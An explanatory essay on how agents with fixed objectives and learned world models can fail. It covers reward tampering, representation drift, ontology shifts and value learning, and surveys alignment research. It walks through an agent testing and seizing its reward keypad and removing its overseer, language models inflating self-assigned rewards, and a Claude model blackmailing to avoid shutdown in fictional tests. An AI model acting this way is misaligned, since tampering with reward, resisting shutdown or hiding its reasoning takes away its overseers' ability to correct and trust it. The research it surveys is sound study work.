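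Everitt and colleagues also find an odd side effect of basing reward on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the world model represents 90 percent confidence that a bed is dry as (0.9, 0.1), and after an update it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The fixed reward code would now encourage the opposite behavior. A TI-considering agent that foresaw this might try to prevent updates to its world model, even ones that made its predictions more accurate, while a TI-ignoring agent would have no incentive to do so.

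### The case that advanced agents would seize their reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its reward because it can't be sure what the reward depends on. Suppose the gardener scores the robot's work by typing a number on a keypad. The robot's experience fits both the theory that reward comes from healthy plants and the theory that it comes from whatever number someone types. The robot can test these theories by pressing a key itself.

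The test takes one step. With the earlier payoffs, the robot then earns 10 points in each of the remaining nine steps if the keypad theory is right, for a total of 90. If the theory is wrong, it goes back to work and earns 9. Even if the robot gives the theory only a 10 percent chance, testing has an expected score of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 9 = 17.1 points, compared with 10 for working. Testing has the higher expected score whenever that chance is above about 1.2 percent.

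If the test succeeds, the robot has a reason to keep control of the keypad for as long as possible and to remove anything that might threaten that control, including the gardener. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy, leaving none for growing food.

Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, discusses the paper's six assumptions and how each might fail.

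| Assumption | A case where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | Agents that never ask where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Agents that assume the worst, or that stay close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the keypad theory | A program that has only ever seen chess boards |
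| Testing the theories is cheap | Agents that plan only a short way ahead |
| With enough kinds of action, it can probably do whatever theory doesn't rule out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator during each task |
| It can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | AI that never becomes so capable |

If the greenhouse robot plans only two steps ahead, the test is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points and working is worth 2, so the robot works instead of testing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each action by the worst of the theories it considers plausible. Over ten steps, that agent values the test at only 9 points and working at 10, so it also chooses to work. Both remedies limit what the agent can achieve, since many useful projects take a long time or begin with an experiment that might fail.

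The skeptics who deny that trained agents seek reward reject the first assumption. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what raises the score and then pursue it. The example shows that a very general agent must be able to seek reward, but not that it must value reward above everything else. One reader offered the counterexample of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation, but refuses them because they would change his goals. The monk judges the future by his present values, as the current-function agents do.

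Cohen is also unimpressed by those agents. He calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for an agent that plans with a known function, since such an agent has no need to model the function as something it could change. He considers tampering with the inputs the real danger, and thinks basing reward on beliefs would require a perfect hand-written world model. Everitt and colleagues require only code that can accurately interpret the agent's beliefs, but no one yet knows how to write that for a complex learned model either.

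Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 39 percent or more. This estimate depends heavily on his guesses about whether governments or other groups would stop people from building such agents, so it is a poor measure of how sound the argument is.

### Reward terms that have never fired

In 2026, Byrnes described another route to tampering. In most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a reward term that has never fired has had no effect on the agent's current goals. An agent that understood itself well enough might permanently delete the term before reaching a situation where the term would fire.

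Suppose the greenhouse code subtracts 50 points for injuring a person, and the robot has never injured anyone. A faster route would gain 2 points but carries a 10 percent risk of injuring the gardener. A planner that runs the code on predicted outcomes calculates an expected penalty of 5 points and rejects the route. It would also choose to keep the penalty, because without it a future version of the robot would take such routes.

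A robot that relies on a learned critic may predict no loss from deleting its penalty for injury, because no injury has ever trained the critic. The robot currently estimates that the faster route is good, and the penalty might later train it to avoid that route. Deleting the penalty therefore protects its current preferences. Judging the future by present values protects the hand-written objective only if those values already include all of it.

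Designers could activate each term of the objective during training, for example by simulating injuries, but the critic would still have to recognize real injuries. The danger also depends on the robot understanding its own training and being able to edit the code. A simple greenhouse robot would need neither ability.

### Experiments with self-assigned rewards

Researchers have mostly studied reward tampering with theory and small demonstrations. *AIXIjs* (2017), for instance, includes a grid with a tile that lets an agent replace every later reward with a number of about $10^{16}$. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the incentive in training. (Wireheading is another name for reward tampering, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.)

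Two language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded each of its answers and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it still graded its answers, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the control condition, it received the outside reward and did not grade itself. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

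When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92, but it was about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect on reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added the rest. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so tampering did not always stop a model from doing the task.

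The experiment gave these models direct control of the reward, and training strengthened whatever raised it, so they did not have to discover a way to tamper or plan how to use it. The results are good evidence that training will lead a model to exploit a reward channel within easy reach, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent that plans would break into a protected one. Taking the grades out of the reward removed the direct incentive to inflate them, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate them if it realized that good grades could influence whether people deploy it.

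## When the world model changes under a fixed objective

Ordinary learning in the rest of the system can change what the objective module rewards, even if the agent never tampers with the module. This happened when the greenhouse robot's $z_{17}$ term came to reward bright lamps instead of green leaves.

### A rotation with no effect on prediction

Suppose the robot's latent state has only two numbers. The first measures how far the motor's temperature is above average, and the second does the same for the lamps' brightness. The objective module contains the fixed cost $C(z) = z_1$, so a hot motor is bad and bright lamps don't matter. Further training then rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, which sends $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(-z_2, z_1)$.

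| Event | Latent state before | Cost before | Latent state after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The motor overheats | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| The lamps are bright | (0, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

The robot no longer has any reason to protect its motor, and it now has a reason to turn on the lamps.

The world model predicts as accurately after the rotation as before. Suppose the old world model multiplied the first number by 0.5 at each step and the second by 0.9. After the motor overheats, it predicts (0.5, 0). If the encoder then produces (0.6, 0), the error is 0.1. After the rotation, the world model only has to swap its two multipliers. It predicts (0, 0.5), the encoder produces (0, 0.6), and the error is still 0.1. The error also stays the same for every other event, because a rotation doesn't change distances. A programmer who monitored only the prediction error would therefore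 not notice a problem.

### How far training fixes the coordinates

Recent theory says that this freedom is built into one popular way of training world models. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied LeJEPA, the method behind LeWorldModel. It pulls the encodings of neighboring moments together while keeping the whole set of encodings in a bell-shaped cloud. They assume a world whose true variables $z$ are independent, follow bell curves and change a little at each step:

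$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the present carries over. They prove that the best possible encoder always produces $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

The proof compares how strongly different features of the world correlate with their own next values. A feature that is linear in the true variables has a correlation of $\rho$, a quadratic one has $\rho^2$, and so on. With $\rho = 0.9$, a purely linear feature scores 0.9, while one that is 80 percent linear and 20 percent quadratic scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, so training removes the quadratic part. But rotating a linear feature gives another linear feature with the same score, so training does not determine which rotation is learned.

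Adding actions doesn't remove the ambiguity. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, consider a world that follows $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$ plus noise, where $a_t$ is the action. For any rotation $Q$, an encoder that outputs $Qz$ reaches the lowest possible loss if its predictor is

$$F_Q(y, a) = QAQ^{\top} y + QBa$$

Swapping the two multipliers is a special case of this. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that when the latent state has more dimensions than the world has variables, training also doesn't determine which part of the latent space holds the useful information.

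With real data, the learned variables can differ from the true ones by more than a rotation. Klindt and colleagues proved that, within the class of worlds they study, the guarantee holds only when the variables follow bell curves. They then trained encoders on pictures of a simulated two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from bell curves, a linear formula accounted for up to 95 percent of the variation. When they used recordings of a trained policy moving the arm, the overall figure never exceeded 50 percent.

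None of this shows that an encoder will rotate if its training continues. The theorems describe where training can end up, and a network that has already reached a good solution may stay close to it. But if it drifted, training on prediction alone would not bring it back, and a new encoder trained from scratch could end up at a different rotation.

Klindt and colleagues prove that a rotation doesn't change the planned actions or their total cost if the cost function is unaffected by rotations. The straight-line distance to a goal picture is one such cost function, provided that the software encodes the picture again with the new encoder. Rotations do affect LeCun's drives, because each has to pick out one particular thing, such as heat or pain.

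Even an objective that measures distance to the goal can rank plans differently after the world model changes, depending on the distance formula. Suppose one plan ends (1, 0) away from the goal and another ends (0.6, 0.6) away. Adding the absolute values of the coordinates gives 1 and 1.2, so the first plan wins. If the model's representation rotates by 45 degrees, the sums become about 1.41 and 0.85, and the second plan wins. V-JEPA 2-AC uses this kind of sum, but its encoder is frozen, so its representation doesn't rotate.

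*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to undo most of the rotation. No test of the latent states' distribution can detect the rotation, because the distribution is round and looks the same from every angle. The method relies on different variables affecting different parts of what the agent observes. Motor temperature might affect one gauge, while lamp brightness might affect half the pixels in the camera image. A rotated coordinate mixes the two variables, so it affects both the gauge and the pixels. The method searches for the rotation in which the coordinates affect as few observations as possible, and it works on encoders that are already trained.

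Under the paper's assumptions, this recovers every individual variable, but not the variables' order or signs. With two variables, eight arrangements remain, and $z_1$ still represents the lamps in four of them. Prediction can't determine which coordinate and sign the cost should use, but one recording of an overheating motor under average lighting would be enough to choose them.

### When the concepts themselves change

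A rotation keeps all the old distinctions, so it is reversible in principle. Learning can also replace the concepts the designers used to state the objective, which is called an ontology shift. In an example from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it, the goal has no clear meaning. The paper also proposes a way to carry the goal over to the new model.

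The idea is to build a map $\phi$ from the new model back to the old one. For each new state $s$, the map gives a probability to every old state $o$. The new utility is then the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To choose the map, de Blanc looks for two translations, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the prediction back, it should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts both translations to reduce the total mismatch, measured in KL divergence, as far as it can.

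In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four positions, the same map would give the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5, which is a reasonable answer but not the only one.

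The choice of map from the old model to the new one can matter more when a concept splits. Suppose an agent values diamonds, and its old model classifies every hard, clear, sparkling stone as a diamond. A better model separates real diamonds from look-alikes. The agent can afford either one diamond or ten look-alikes.

| How the map treats a look-alike | Value of one diamond | Value of ten look-alikes | The agent buys |
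|---|---|---|---|
| As half a diamond | 1 | 5 | Look-alikes |
| As nothing | 1 | 0 | The diamond |

The choice changes when a look-alike counts as a tenth of a diamond. De Blanc's criterion would set that fraction by how closely the look-alikes behave like diamonds in the old model, regardless of why anyone wanted diamonds. A jeweler and a costume designer could need different maps even if they started with the same old model.

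De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "diamond maximizer" problem isolates the same difficulty. The problem is how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, assuming unlimited computing power. Diamond is a convenient choice because people agree on what it is, unlike happiness or justice. It is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. But this definition doesn't specify how to identify carbon atoms in whatever model of physics the program learns, and that model might describe the world in terms of particles or fields that its programmers had never heard of.

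### The pointers problem

For human values, the old model is the one in a person's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people care about things in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than raw sensations or the positions of molecules. They also care about how these things really are, so a parent wants a child to be happy, not merely to look happy.

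These two facts are hard to combine. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. An AI that plans with the person's model will make wrong predictions wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the thing the person values. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a concept in the person's model.

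Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of the worlds has a genocide under way, but the pictures show it only if the news has covered it. The AI could learn that the person objects to news coverage of mass graves rather than to the genocide itself. Learning from people's choices has a similar problem, because many people care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

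Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a partial answer by working out when a concept is certain to have a counterpart in another model. Take two parts of the world, such as two separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The concept has to meet two conditions:

- Either region alone is enough to determine it. Each region has the same temperature, so measuring one is enough.
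- Once it is known, the details of one region reveal nothing further about the other.

If both conditions hold, any other model that makes the same predictions about the two regions and fully explains the connection between them must contain enough information to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, so only concepts that meet both conditions have this guarantee. Both results hold approximately when the conditions do.

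This helps explain why temperature survived the move to quantum physics. But the theorem assumes that the two models agree in their predictions about the regions, and agents often change their concepts because a new model predicts better. The guarantee can cover thermometer readings that both models predict equally well, but not a test that separates diamonds from look-alikes if the old model predicted the same result for both. Many concepts that people care about may also not meet the conditions.

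### Byrnes's updating dilemma

The agents Byrnes studies have a further difficulty, because their goals are learned values that hardwired signals correct. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) separates two kinds of learning. One improves the agent's picture of the world, and the other adjusts the agent's desires to match the reward function more closely. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda is the first kind, and coming to enjoy a new hobby is the second.

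If the adjustments to its desires never stop, the agent learns to want whatever the reward function actually rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Designers could stop adjusting the desires once they look right, but Byrnes doubts that there would be a good moment to stop, since a bad desire, such as wanting only to seem honest, may form before a good one.

Even if the designers chose a good moment to stop correcting the agent, it would go on learning about the world, and the concepts its desires are attached to would change. Suppose the greenhouse robot has learned to value "the gardener is pleased" when its designers stop correcting it. A year later, it distinguishes a gardener who is delighted from one who is relieved, polite or too tired to complain. Its old desire doesn't determine which of these it should value. Byrnes suggests that an agent in this position might form a preference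 more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also drop the old concept and build new ones that start out neutral, which would leave it indifferent to the gardener.

Byrnes thinks people tend to underestimate this problem because a phrase like "human flourishing" partly means "good". When someone asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it and check how they feel. An AGI without human-like drives would have the phrase's old associations but no equivalent feelings to check. One commenter objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had already addressed this in his post, where he says those cases are less new to a language model than they seem because online text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

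Brains may compromise by pausing some updates only in some situations. In Byrnes's account of social instincts, the predictor that recognizes other people learns only when a person is present, but it keeps working when nobody is. Most people therefore don't learn to stop caring about absent friends, even though betraying them might go unpunished. Pausing some of an AGI's updates in this way might protect its values better than stopping them completely, but someone would still have to choose the situations.

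In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes calls this choice the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, and says he used to go in circles, rejecting a plan because it took one option and then rejecting its replacement because it took the other. He now leans toward continuing to update, mainly because people already live this way. Their values change as they meet new situations, and they would face the same dilemma even if AGI were impossible. He also hopes that an AGI would use its foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

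The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because human values change slowly and other people of similar power notice and push back. The appeal to foresight also assumes that the AGI's values are good when it starts protecting them. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can protect a mistaken objective as carefully as a good one.

Byrnes thinks avoiding new technology would only postpone the problem, because an AGI could overturn its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy. Another option would be to give the AGI a goal so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous. He doesn't know of such a goal that would also be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting the world from other AIs. Maximizing diamond might be precise enough, but it would be unsafe because a universe full of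 diamond would have no people.

### Keeping the meaning or restoring it

An objective that uses only raw sensor readings is unaffected by rotations and new concepts in the world model. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universally capable agent, maximizes the numbers on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the outside world, and an agent may manipulate the signal, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

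Designers can sometimes use sensor data during training to make the latent state represent physical quantities. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) tested how well the orientation of a robot's gripper could be read from latent states. With LeWorldModel, which learns by prediction alone, the readings had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true orientation. When training also required the latent state to represent the robot's physical state, the correlation was 0.98. This makes it much more practical to penalize awkward gripper positions, but the method needs a sensor or simulator that can supply the true physical state.

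Freezing the encoder prevents rotation. This suits a robot arm with a limited job, but Byrnes rules out stopping an AGI from learning about the world, because an AGI that can't learn couldn't get anything important done. If designers freeze only the encoder and let the layers above it keep learning, concepts like "the gardener is pleased" can still change in those layers.

Another remedy is to let the encoder change and keep correcting the objective module to match. The designers store recordings of events along with the cost that each one should have. After each round of training, they encode the recordings again and fit new weights $w$ to reduce

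$$\sum_i \big( w \cdot h(x_i) - c_i \big)^2$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the new latent state for recording $i$ and $c_i$ is its intended cost. In the rotation example, the overheating motor now has the latent state (0, 1) and should cost 1, while the bright lamps have (−1, 0) and should cost 0. The only weights that fit are (0, 1), so the module now uses $z_2$ and penalizes hot motors again. Two events are enough for two numbers. LeWorldModel's 192 numbers would need at least 192 suitably different events to fix every weight.

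Here the module's weights have to change to keep its meaning the same, whereas a fixed objective usually has fixed weights. The weights must be fitted only to the stored costs, so that training can't lower the cost by shrinking the weights.

Animal brains suggest that this kind of correction is practical. The set of neurons that respond to something can change gradually even when the animal's behavior stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded neural responses to smells in mice. A classifier trained on the first day's recordings performed close to chance after 32 days.

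In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), Rule, Loback and colleagues analyzed recordings from mice that ran a familiar virtual maze for weeks. A fixed readout of the animal's position and movement became less accurate as the neural code drifted, but small, continual adjustments kept a readout accurate over many days. The researchers calculated that real synapses could change by the required amount. In *Self-healing codes* (2022), Rule and O'Leary showed in simulations that a readout could follow gradual drift without outside error signals if the code contained enough redundancy.

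These studies are good evidence that a readout can follow a code that rotates or shifts slowly. They are weaker evidence that brains do this, because the researchers in the maze study fitted the readouts themselves. The mice were also doing a familiar task, with no new concepts to learn. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem similarly keeps correcting the thought assessors, but this works only while the hardwired signal still marks the right thing.

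A readout also becomes inaccurate if the code it reads changes faster than anyone corrects the readout. In the comments on *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes asked how an immutable cost could work with latent variables that keep changing. Leventov replied that immutability is a matter of degree. In his view, an "immutable" module learns very slowly, each time engineers release a new version, and the world model could learn slowly as well. The critic, the interpretability tools and people's understanding of the AI could then keep up with the world model's changes. He suggested that the model's highest-level concepts might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time.

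Slow learning is not enough by itself. Suppose the robot's latent space rotates by one degree a month. After one month, an overheating motor still has a cost of 0.9998 and the bright lamps have a cost of −0.017, errors too small to affect most plans. Monthly corrections would keep the errors that small, but without them the motor's cost falls to zero in seven and a half years, and the early changes may be too slight for anyone to notice. An AI that took five years to revise its main concepts would also be a poor scientist, so a developer with faster competitors would be tempted to speed up its learning.

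Stored labels also can't settle a question that nobody had thought of when making the recordings. If the people who labeled the stones couldn't tell diamonds from look-alikes, some recordings marked "diamond" show look-alikes, and refitting the readout to those labels would preserve the confusion. Somebody has to decide whether look-alikes count, and the agent has to ask before it buys any.

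## What the designs share and where they differ

All of these designs contain an objective that training does not change. They differ in how much that objective influences the agent's next action.

| Design | What the objective reads | Who supplies it | Does it score options before the agent acts? | Learned part behind the choice | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Latent state | Programmers | Yes when planning, no when the policy acts alone | World model and critic, or the policy | Nobody has written the drives that protect people, and learned costs can outweigh the rest |
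| V-JEPA 2-AC | Latent states of a predicted outcome and a goal picture | A user chooses the picture, programmers the distance formula | Yes | World model | A scene can look like the goal and still be far from it |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Innate senses and thought assessors | Programmers | Yes, but it usually copies a learned guess | Valence assessor | The agent comes to want things the code never mentioned |
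| TD-MPC2 and MuZero | Events in the task or game | Programmers or the game's rules | No, learned predictions do | World model, reward head, critic and policy | Search favors overestimates |
| DreamerV3 | Events in the task or game | Programmers | No | Policy | The policy learns from errors in imagined practice |
| Distilled policy | Whatever its planner's objective read | Programmers | No | Policy | It copies a shortcut that worked only in training |
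| Planner with a frozen detector | Camera images or latent state | People who label examples | Yes | World model and detector | Search finds the detector's mistakes |
| Everitt's current-function agent | Predicted states | Programmers | Yes | World model | It fakes the inputs or protects a mistaken objective |
| De Blanc's agent | States of an old world model | Programmers | Yes, after translation | New world model and the translation | The translation can blur a distinction that matters |

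### Where values return to learned weights

The critic, the reward head, the learned detector and the policy all put values back into learned weights. Further experience can correct a critic or a reward head, but errors in a frozen detector remain until people relabel them, and errors in a distilled policy remain until it has new plans to copy.

The fixed objective has the most control in V-JEPA 2-AC, which needs none of these parts because it only has to move a robot arm a short distance to match a photograph. LeCun's planner would score every plan with both hardwired and learned costs. The more a task depends on distant consequences or on people, the more of the score has to come from learned weights.

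Songbirds show the same mixture. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches that memory. The genome encodes the instinct to copy but not the song itself, so the standard for a good note depends on which tutor the bird heard.

### Values in the same weights as everything else

A language model has no separate place for values. Its first and longest stage of training teaches it to predict text, most of it written by people, so the same weights come to represent what robbery is and how people feel about it. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on rewards. A reward model may supply some of those rewards, but it usually isn't running when people use the finished chatbot. Dreamer's policy is similar in this respect, although it started from random weights rather than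 from a model that already imitated human writing.

Experiments can test how well such values carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In three fictional tests, the model worked as an agent and could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one case, it reasoned that news of an engineer's affair would give it leverage to prevent its shutdown. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and averaged each copy's rate of misbehavior over the three tests.

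| Added training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI turning down very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers that reason about the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples worked best for their size, although they looked least like the tests, because the user had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. They also improved results on a broader automated audit. Training directly on near-copies of the tests lowered the test score but didn't reduce misbehavior on held-out audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate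 was 19 percent.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety examples were nearly all chats, so when the model worked as an agent it fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave, including science fiction. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. A value in shared weights can depend on the setting, and even on the character the model is playing, whereas a hand-written cost for an overheating motor would be the same whatever the robot was called.

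Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI has had better results by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report gains on dozens of benchmarks, which extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on one open model but got much weaker results on two others. They suspect that their synthetic training data was too poor for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Good values can evidently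 generalize well beyond the training examples, but developers still have to find out by trial which examples produce this effect.

### What imitation contributes

Byrnes thinks today's language models are milder than planners would be because most of their abilities come from imitation. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that imitation produces roughly human behavior, both good and bad, while reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the score. His example of a badly behaved imitator is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, whose craziness had "a very human flavor".

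He uses made-up numbers to compare the two kinds of training. Suppose random output would complete a task with a probability of $10^{-100}$. Imitation raises this to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, the contributions are

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10$$

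One reader objected that bits are a poor measure of what matters for alignment. A model's knowledge of which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up bits but has no bearing on safety, while its goals might take up very few. Byrnes largely agreed but replied that goals come from imitation too. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, such a prediction can become an action.

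The objection still weakens the numerical argument, since ten well-placed bits could change a model's motives as much as its success rate. Byrnes also admits he can't work out from first principles how fast the niceness models get from imitation is diluted by reinforcement learning, but he considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of it already causes visible problems.

If he is right about imitation, separating the objective from the rest of the agent has a drawback. A planner that gets its competence from search and reward has no human habits to guide it in situations its objective doesn't cover. The greenhouse planner with no penalty for tripping people leaves its hose across the path. A language model has learned from many accounts of people falling over things, and might coil up the hose without being told to.

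Supporters of shared weights can therefore treat the mixture of knowledge and values as an advantage. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger compares what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want if they knew much more and had reflected much longer, and finds the choice close but would probably pick Claude. Hubinger is still very worried about future models. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a theory of why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs.

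The strongest part of this case concerns concepts. Programmers don't know how to write a function of latent states that picks out human pain, but a language model already uses the word much as people do, and its developers can explain in plain language why causing pain is wrong. A planner could use those concepts if its objective module were a frozen language model. But its search would then favor plans that the language model wrongly rates as good, as it would with any frozen detector. Reinforcement learning can put similar pressure on a chatbot's own concepts, so the advantage is greatest when the chatbot's behavior still comes mostly from imitation.

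### Inspection

V-JEPA 2-AC's objective is the easiest to inspect because it consists of a short distance formula and a photograph of the goal. DreamerV3's reward for Minecraft is hardly longer. But reading a reward function is much more useful when the agent also uses it to score its options. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin even though their reward code was correct and rewarded only collecting coins. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner does minimize the distance in its formula, but that distance is measured between the outputs of an encoder that nobody can read line by line.

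Checking a critic or a policy requires the same kind of tools that researchers are developing for language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

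Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons also help auditors uncover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, although neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Language models have had one advantage here, because they often write out their reasoning. That advantage may be shrinking, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A planner of LeCun's kind would not produce such a record, because it reasons in latent states. Its designers could read the hardwired costs and list the cost of each plan, but they would need interpretability tools to find out why the critic rated one plan above another.

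### Replacement

V-JEPA 2-AC is the easiest to redirect, but if its goal is badly chosen, nothing else in its objective restrains the plan. LeCun's planner would respond just as quickly to an edited drive and would keep its other drives, though its critic would still need to relearn. The designs that act on learned rewards or a trained policy need retraining before they can be redirected.

A capable agent also has to allow the replacement. Everitt's TI-ignoring agent would allow it, but this would leave its objective less protected against accidental damage.

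Users can give a language model a new task in a sentence, without any training, but developers have more trouble removing something it has already learned. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Those methods targeted facts about cyberattacks, so the result is only weak evidence about values. Still, it gives a developer who tries to train away a bad motive some reason to wonder whether the motive is still there.

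Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how to build some separation into a language model from the start, by confining knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses to modules that developers can switch off. Values would probably be harder to confine, because they affect what a model does with almost everything it knows.

### Resistance to drift

A frozen encoder protects best against drift in what the objective means, but it prevents the agent from representing anything new. Raw sensor readings are also stable, though they leave out most of what people care about. Refitting the objective to stored recordings lets the encoder keep learning but requires a continuing supply of labels. The corrections in Byrnes's design would keep the agent's desires close to what the code rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake.

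Separation may explain less of this stability than it seems to. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, as Asterisk notes, so a deployed chatbot resists drift about as well as a frozen encoder does, and it too stops learning. Its values are at risk when developers train it again. Claude's improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so it was a fairly gentle test. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. A hand-written objective would stay the same through such retraining, but any critic or policy trained alongside it could still learn to cheat.
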